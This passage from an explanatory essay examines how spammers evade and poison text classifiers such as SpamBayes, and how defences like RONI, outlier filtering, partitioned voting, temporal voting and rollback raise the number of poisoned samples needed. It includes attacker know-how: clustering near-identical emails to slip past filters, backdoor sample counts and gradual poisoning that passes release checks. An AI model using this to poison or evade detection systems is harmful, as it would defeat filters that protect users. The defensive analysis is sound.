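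The same thing seems to happen on a larger scale. By 2004, so many spammers had added random dictionary words to their emails that the words had become evidence of spam. Adding them made an email look *more* like spam to both of Lowd and Meek's filters.

But retraining can't defeat a trick that hides the message from the classifier. Biggio and Roli report that spammers began putting their text into images in 2005. Operators responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures, and spammers then added visual noise to make the text harder for the software to read. Retraining a word-based filter on these emails would have helped little, because the filter never received the advert's words.

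Retraining on evasive spam can make evasion less effective, but it also exposes the filter to poisoning. Spam padded with everyday words closely resembles the emails in the dictionary attack, so training on it can also make the filter mark legitimate mail as spam. Wittel and Wu recognised this risk and called for tests of how such retraining affects false positives.

In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the side effect seems to have been small. They compared filters at a fixed false positive rate, so a serious loss of legitimate mail would have shown up as less spam blocked. Their messages contained at most 100 added words, not 90,000, and the filters had hundreds of thousands of clean emails to counteract them. A small personal filter would have less protection. If an operator stops retraining to avoid this risk, every evasion trick that works will keep working, so the practical choice is usually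 which messages to train on and how much weight to give them.

### Theoretical limits on both attacks

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) derives limits for evasion and poisoning from the same mathematical fact. If something consists of many independent parts, almost every combination of those parts is only a few changes away from any reasonably large set of combinations. For evasion, the parts are pieces of one input, such as words, and the set contains the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For poisoning, the parts are the training examples, and the set contains the training sets that produce a bad classifier.

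In both cases, if there are N parts and the bad outcome has a probability δ without an attack, an attacker can make it happen with a probability of at least 1 − γ by changing no more than about

√(N · ln(1/(δγ)))

parts. Suppose that δ and γ are both 1%. For a text of 300 words, the attacker has to change at most 53 of them. For a training set of 10,000 examples, the attacker has to replace at most about 300, and for a million examples about 3,000. The poisoned examples can even have correct labels.

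The formula supports the view that poisoning takes more effort than evasion, since a training set has far more parts than a text, and each part is a whole message instead of a word. But it only gives an upper bound on the number of changes needed, so it doesn't rule out attacks of either kind that need far fewer. It also makes assumptions that don't fit spam well. It treats the words in a text as independent, which they aren't. It counts any changed text that the classifier gets wrong as a success, even a harmless email that the filter blocks, which doesn't help a spammer. And it assumes that the poisoner sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace, whereas someone sending emails can only add to it.

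The result is compatible with the work of Gao and colleagues, who found that learning can remain possible if the number of replaced examples grows more slowly than the training set. The formula depends on δ, the learner's chance of getting the text wrong. If δ shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, ln(1/δ) grows in proportion to the set's size, N, and so does the number of examples the attacker may have to replace.

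In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assign a cost to each change to a message and study how an attacker can learn enough from querying a classifier to evade it at low cost. They present efficient algorithms for doing this with linear classifiers, so a spammer who can query such a filter doesn't need to know its weights in advance.

### Which attack operators report

People who run or study filters have mostly reported evasion. When the paper on poisoning SpamBayes came out, Justin Mason, who created the SpamAssassin filter, told the SpamBayes mailing list that it resembled the 2004 Dalhousie work and that he hadn't seen spammers using those attacks (Mason, 2008, *interesting paper*). This fits the Berkeley group's observation that spammers mostly used evasion.

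Evasion is still easy to find in phishing emails. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for ten ways of disguising the body of an email in 386 verified phishing emails. Two of them, putting text in images and encoding it in Base64, were associated with significantly lower scores from the spam filter they used. Spammers had first put text in images twenty years earlier, and Base64 makes text unreadable until the mail program decodes it. Chen and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use, though that doesn't mean the senders used AI to get past a filter.

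The attempts to poison Gmail's classifier, described earlier, are the main exception. They fit the break-even calculation because Gmail has so many users that a spammer could spread the cost of poisoning the classifier over a very large number of messages.

These reports probably understate how common poisoning is, because recipients can often tell when an advert is disguised, while an email sent to poison the classifier may look like ordinary junk.

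## How far do defences raise the number of samples needed?

Defences can greatly raise the number of samples an attacker needs to cause errors on many texts. But most do little against a backdoor or an attack on one chosen email, because the retrained classifier still behaves normally on nearly everything an operator would test. Voting among separately trained classifiers helps against both kinds of attack, but each classifier learns from less data.

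### Testing each email before training on it

An operator who can't recognise a poisoned email by reading it can still measure what training on it does to the filter. Nelson and colleagues built a defence for SpamBayes on this idea and called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email, it works like this:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 for validation.
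2. Train one small filter on the 20 emails and a second on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many of the 50 validation emails each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the differences.
5. Leave the new email out of the training data if it causes many extra errors.

The training sets are kept tiny so that a single email has a visible effect. If a word occurs in one of ten legitimate emails and none of ten spam emails, one attack email containing it raises the word's SpamBayes score from 0.25 to 0.48, which is close to neutral. In an archive of 10,000 emails with the same proportions, the score would rise only from 0.001 to 0.003.

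In the test, RONI caught every dictionary-attack email and raised no false alarms. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam email reduced that number by more than 4.4. A cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore keeps out this attack however many of these emails the attacker sends.

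Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and the false-alarm result is the weaker half of it because they tried only 120 ordinary spam emails. If RONI wrongly rejected 1% of such emails, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms about 30% of the time. They also didn't test an attacker who shortens the word lists until each email does no more harm than ordinary spam. Shorter lists would take more emails, so RONI would probably still raise the number needed, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

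RONI failed against the focused attack because it measures errors on mail that has already arrived, while the attack targets an email that hasn't. If no validation email mentions the rival bidder's products, an attack email full of those product names looks as harmless as any other spam. The attacker still needs only about 100 emails to block a third of the targets.

The operator has to train ten small filters per email, or 100,000 for a week with 10,000 emails. That is feasible for SpamBayes, which trains by counting words, but would take a great deal of computation for a neural classifier.

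### Moving the cut-offs

Nelson and colleagues' second defence leaves the attack emails in the training data and adjusts the filter's cut-offs instead. A dictionary attack tends to raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail.

To find new cut-offs, the operator trains on half of the data and scores the other half. For each possible cut-off t, the operator counts the spam emails that score below it, S, and the legitimate emails that score above it, H, and calculates

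g(t) = S / (S + H)

If 5 spam emails score below t and 95 legitimate emails score above it, g is 0.05. One version of the defence sets the boundary between "ham" and "unsure" at the t where g is 0.05, and the boundary between "unsure" and "spam" where g is 0.95. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these cut-offs, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam during the attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, so the user has to sort the spam by hand. The defence hinders an attacker who wants legitimate mail sent to the spam folder, but an attacker who wants the user to give up on the filter still needs only about a hundred emails.

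### Discarding unusual examples

Many operators could stop the original dictionary attack with a length limit. By the earlier estimate, the attacker would then need about 31,000 texts instead of 101. The limit has almost no downside for the operator, but it doesn't affect the focused attack, whose emails can be short.

Outlier filtering extends this idea from length to all of a text's features. Before each training round, the operator discards the examples that look least like the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five ways of measuring this:

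- the distance from the average of the example's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages (the "slab" filter)
- how badly a classifier trained on all the data fits the example
- how much of the example lies outside the main patterns of variation in the data
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour

These filters stopped all the existing attacks in the experiments, none of which were designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters, and those got through. The nearest-neighbour filter was the easiest to get past. If an attacker sends six nearly identical emails, each has five close neighbours, so the filter keeps them all, however strange they are.

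Grouping the poisoned examples also helps the attacker get past the filter that discards badly fitted examples. That filter relies on a classifier trained on the poisoned data, and training is more likely to fit a group of similar examples than a single odd one. The filters based on class averages are harder to influence, because 3% poison barely moves an average. The attacker can therefore predict roughly where the limit will be and search for the most damaging example inside it.

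Koh and colleagues' 124 poisoned emails did so much damage to the Enron spam classifier because they were designed to evade the filter on its training data. Testing a filter only against attacks designed without it in mind therefore gives a poor idea of how many samples an attacker needs. A filter also discards clean examples, so the classifier may never learn from the mail of a customer who writes unusual emails.

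### Filters on a classifier that updates after every example

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analysed similar filters for online learning. They sorted each filter's settings into three regimes by how many examples an attacker needs to bring the classifier's weights close to a target. In the easy regime, the number grows as slowly as in the formula given earlier. In the hard regime, no number of examples is enough. In the intermediate regime, the attack ranges from needing a few examples to being impossible.

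A limit on the overall size of an example's features always leaves the attacker in the easy regime. When the limit is already small, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples needed, because each one moves the weights half as far. But a tight limit also rejects clean examples, so the classifier learns more slowly.

Filters based on class averages can be in any of the regimes. Each example pushes the weights along its own features, so the attacker wants small examples that point in whatever direction the weights still have to move. A filter that accepts examples with all features close to zero accepts small examples in every direction, which makes the attack easy. If a slab filter is narrow enough to exclude these examples, every example it accepts pushes the classifier towards separating the two averages correctly, so no number of accepted examples can reverse the classifier.

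Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the filters on four datasets, only one of which, the IMDB film reviews, was text. The slab filter could stay in the hard regime while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. In the more realistic test described earlier, with 10% of the stream poisoned, the slab filter again did best on every dataset. Error rates were mostly lowest when the filters kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. On the film reviews, filtering by distance from the class average was no better than limiting size.

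The slab filter is the strongest defence here, although it was also one of the five that Koh and colleagues got past. The attackers' different aims partly explain this. In the online experiments on reaching a target, the attacker tried to reverse the classifier completely, and "hard" means only that the attacker could not reach this target. Koh and colleagues' attacker needed only a boundary that caused many errors. The slab filter restricts examples in just one direction, which is enough to prevent a complete reversal, but with thousands of word features it leaves the attacker many other directions.

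The online filters also had the advantage of class averages that the operator calculated from clean data the attacker couldn't touch. That advantage is hard to maintain over years of retraining because mail changes. A real operator would have to update the averages, and an attacker could then try to move them gradually, as with the centroid detector.

### Training many classifiers and taking a vote

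A certified defence guarantees that the label a classifier gives a particular text will stay the same unless the attacker changes more than a stated number of training examples. The guarantee holds for every possible attack, including those not yet invented.

The simplest such defence is the majority vote, described earlier, among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assign each training example to one of k parts using a fixed calculation on that example. Adding a poisoned text therefore doesn't move any other text to a different part, so it changes at most one vote.

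Suppose there are 100 parts and the classifiers vote 70 to 30 that an email is legitimate. Each inserted text can change at most one vote, so after 19 insertions the result is at worst 51 to 49. The twentieth can produce a tie, which a fixed rule decides, and the twenty-first can reverse the verdict whatever the rule. The attacker therefore needs at least 20 insertions to change the label, regardless of the texts' content or labels. The real number is probably higher, because a single poisoned text often won't change a classifier's vote.

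This defence lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from less data: if the archive holds 10,000 emails, each of the 100 classifiers learns from only 100. Splitting the archive into more parts adds votes for the attacker to change, but it also weakens each classifier and makes the votes closer. The remaining protection depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi didn't test text, but on handwritten digits they could guarantee the verdict on at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee the same share against only nine inserted images.

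An attacker who can change labels but not texts, such as one who only presses "not spam" on other people's mail, is easier to resist. Each classifier can then learn from all the texts, but only from the labels in its own part of the training data. Levine and Feizi used this version to guarantee the classification of half of the CIFAR-10 images against more than 300 changed labels.

The method works better when each classifier needs fewer examples to learn the task. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, doubled the number of poisoned samples it is guaranteed to withstand on CIFAR-10, and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, by changing only how they varied the training images. For text, starting from a language model might have a similar effect, because such a model can learn a new task from fewer labelled examples, though it may bring poison from its own earlier training.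 *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method with *Finite Aggregation*, which copies each piece of data into several overlapping training sets and still takes a majority vote.

Voting could matter most for backdoors, where adding clean data gives so little protection. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a classifier trained without poison. In the SpamBayes example from earlier, seven harmless emails with the same 25 made-up words are enough to get a spam email past a single filter. If 100 filters vote and all of them would normally block the spam, the attacker has to plant seven emails in each of 51 parts, or 357 in total. This assumes that each small filter recognises the spam's own words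 as well as the large one did. It also assumes that the attacker knows which part each email will go to; otherwise, the attack would need even more emails.

### Voting by month

A guarantee based on the number of poisoned texts is weak if the attacker can easily send more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore limit the attacker's time instead of the number of texts. The attacker can't backdate a text, so the operator can rely on its arrival date.

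In their method, the operator trains one new classifier per period on recent data only, and the latest k classifiers vote. Suppose each of 24 classifiers trains on a single month of data and the vote is 18 to 6. An attack that lasts five months can change at most five votes, which at worst leaves 13 to 11, even if the attacker sends a million texts. If each classifier trains on two months of data, a five-month attack reaches six classifiers and can produce a tie.

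Wang and Feizi designed a test around 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months, with a new classifier added each month. This is much closer to a retrained text filter than the image experiments. It also takes little compute, because each round trains one new classifier and leaves the old ones unchanged.

The method protects against a short burst of poisoning, however large, but a spammer who sends a few crafted emails every month eventually poisons the training data of every classifier in the vote. Old classifiers were also not trained on recent spam, so an operator who keeps 24 months of classifiers in the vote loses some of the benefit of retraining.

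### Proving how much one classifier can take

Other researchers try to prove how much poison an ordinary training run can tolerate, without splitting the data. At each update, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a range that must contain each weight, whatever the attacker does within a set budget. If all the classifiers inside the final ranges give a text the same label, an attacker within that budget can't change it. An operator could combine this method with voting.

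*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) seeks guarantees against an attacker who watches an online learner and adapts the poison as it learns. It notes that the closest attacker in earlier work, Wang and Feizi's, poisons the whole dataset at once.

Such ranges can become too wide during training to prove anything. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and an exact limit on the damage.

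So far this works only for very small models. Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, none of them text. On a set of 100 points with two features each (expanded to nine), the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With six or more, it gave a valid but inexact limit. The guarantee also assumes a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, so an operator who shuffles the archive before each round would have to prove it again.

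Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, handle far larger datasets by computing upper and lower bounds instead of an exact number. They ask how many training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits the changed data and gives one chosen text the label the attacker wants. They prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

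For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen text with the wrong label, train a classifier, and count how many of the original examples it gets wrong. These are the averages for four of their text datasets when they represented each text by its words:

| Texts | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
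|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 1.0 | 1,758 (25%) |
| Posts labelled for hate speech | 9,632 | 0.5 | 1,072 (11%) |
| Student essays | 11,678 | 0 | 496 (4%) |
| Tweets labelled by sentiment | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 (24%) |

The gap between the bounds is too wide for an operator to judge how safe a typical text is. The upper bounds also make the classifiers look more robust than they are, because the count includes training examples that a linear classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The lower bound can be more useful for individual texts. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, it was above 500 for 5% of the test cases, though the median was zero.

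The method measures a classifier's resistance to poisoning but does not increase it, and it covers changed labels, not added texts. An operator could use it to find classifications that depend on very few labels and have someone check those labels by hand.

### Limits on sources and checks before release

Operators can also use simpler measures that work with any kind of classifier. They can limit how much training data comes from one source, test each new classifier on trusted examples, compare it with the previous one before release, and go back to the old one if something is wrong. Bursztein, who has experience of such attacks and described the attempts to poison Gmail, recommends the first three, but he doesn't measure how much harder any of them makes an attack.

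For source caps, the earlier SpamBayes counts give a rough idea. The table assumes an archive of a million emails and an attacker whose accounts all send as much as the cap allows:

| Attacker's aim | Emails needed | Accounts, if each may supply 10 emails | Accounts, if each may supply 0.1% of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a common word into evidence of spam | About 82,000 | About 8,200 | About 82 |
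| Do the same to a word in 0.1% of legitimate mail | 752 | 76 | 1 |
| Plant a backdoor that takes 50 examples | 50 | 5 | 1 |

A cap set as a percentage of the archive grows with the archive, so it gives almost no protection against backdoors. A fixed cap on emails per source works better, but it also restricts a bank that sends thousands of genuine statements. Neither cap limits the attacker's total share unless the operator can tell which accounts the same attacker controls. Wang and Feizi note that one attacker can pose as many users, and Microsoft's lawsuit alleged millions of fake accounts. The v/(1 − v) limit on how far a centroid detector can move is therefore only as reliable as the operator's estimate of v, the attacker's share.

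A trusted test set is a collection of texts that are never used for training and whose labels people have checked. Testing the classifier on it easily reveals a broad attack. If a clean filter misclassifies 10 of 1,000 legitimate emails in the set, an attack as damaging as the Usenet one would raise that to about 360. But the backdoor that Wallace and colleagues planted lowered their classifier's ordinary accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, or one text in 1,000. A test set would reveal it only if it contained the trigger phrase.

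Comparing each classifier only with the previous one can miss gradual poisoning. Suppose the operator blocks a release if the error rate rises by more than one percentage point, and an attacker raises it by half a point each week. Every release passes, and after 20 weeks the error rate is 10 points higher. The network detector poisoned by slowly increasing junk traffic was similarly vulnerable. Comparing each release with a fixed early result on the trusted set would reveal the total change, as long as someone updates the set to reflect genuine changes in the mail.

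Hu and Duan's automatic check, described earlier, gives rollback some experimental support, but they tested it on images, not text. An operator who retrains on an archive also has to remove the suspect week's texts, or the next round will train on them again. Each rollback also discards what the filter learned from that week's genuine mail. A spammer who can trigger one every week stops the filter from updating, so old evasion tricks keep working.
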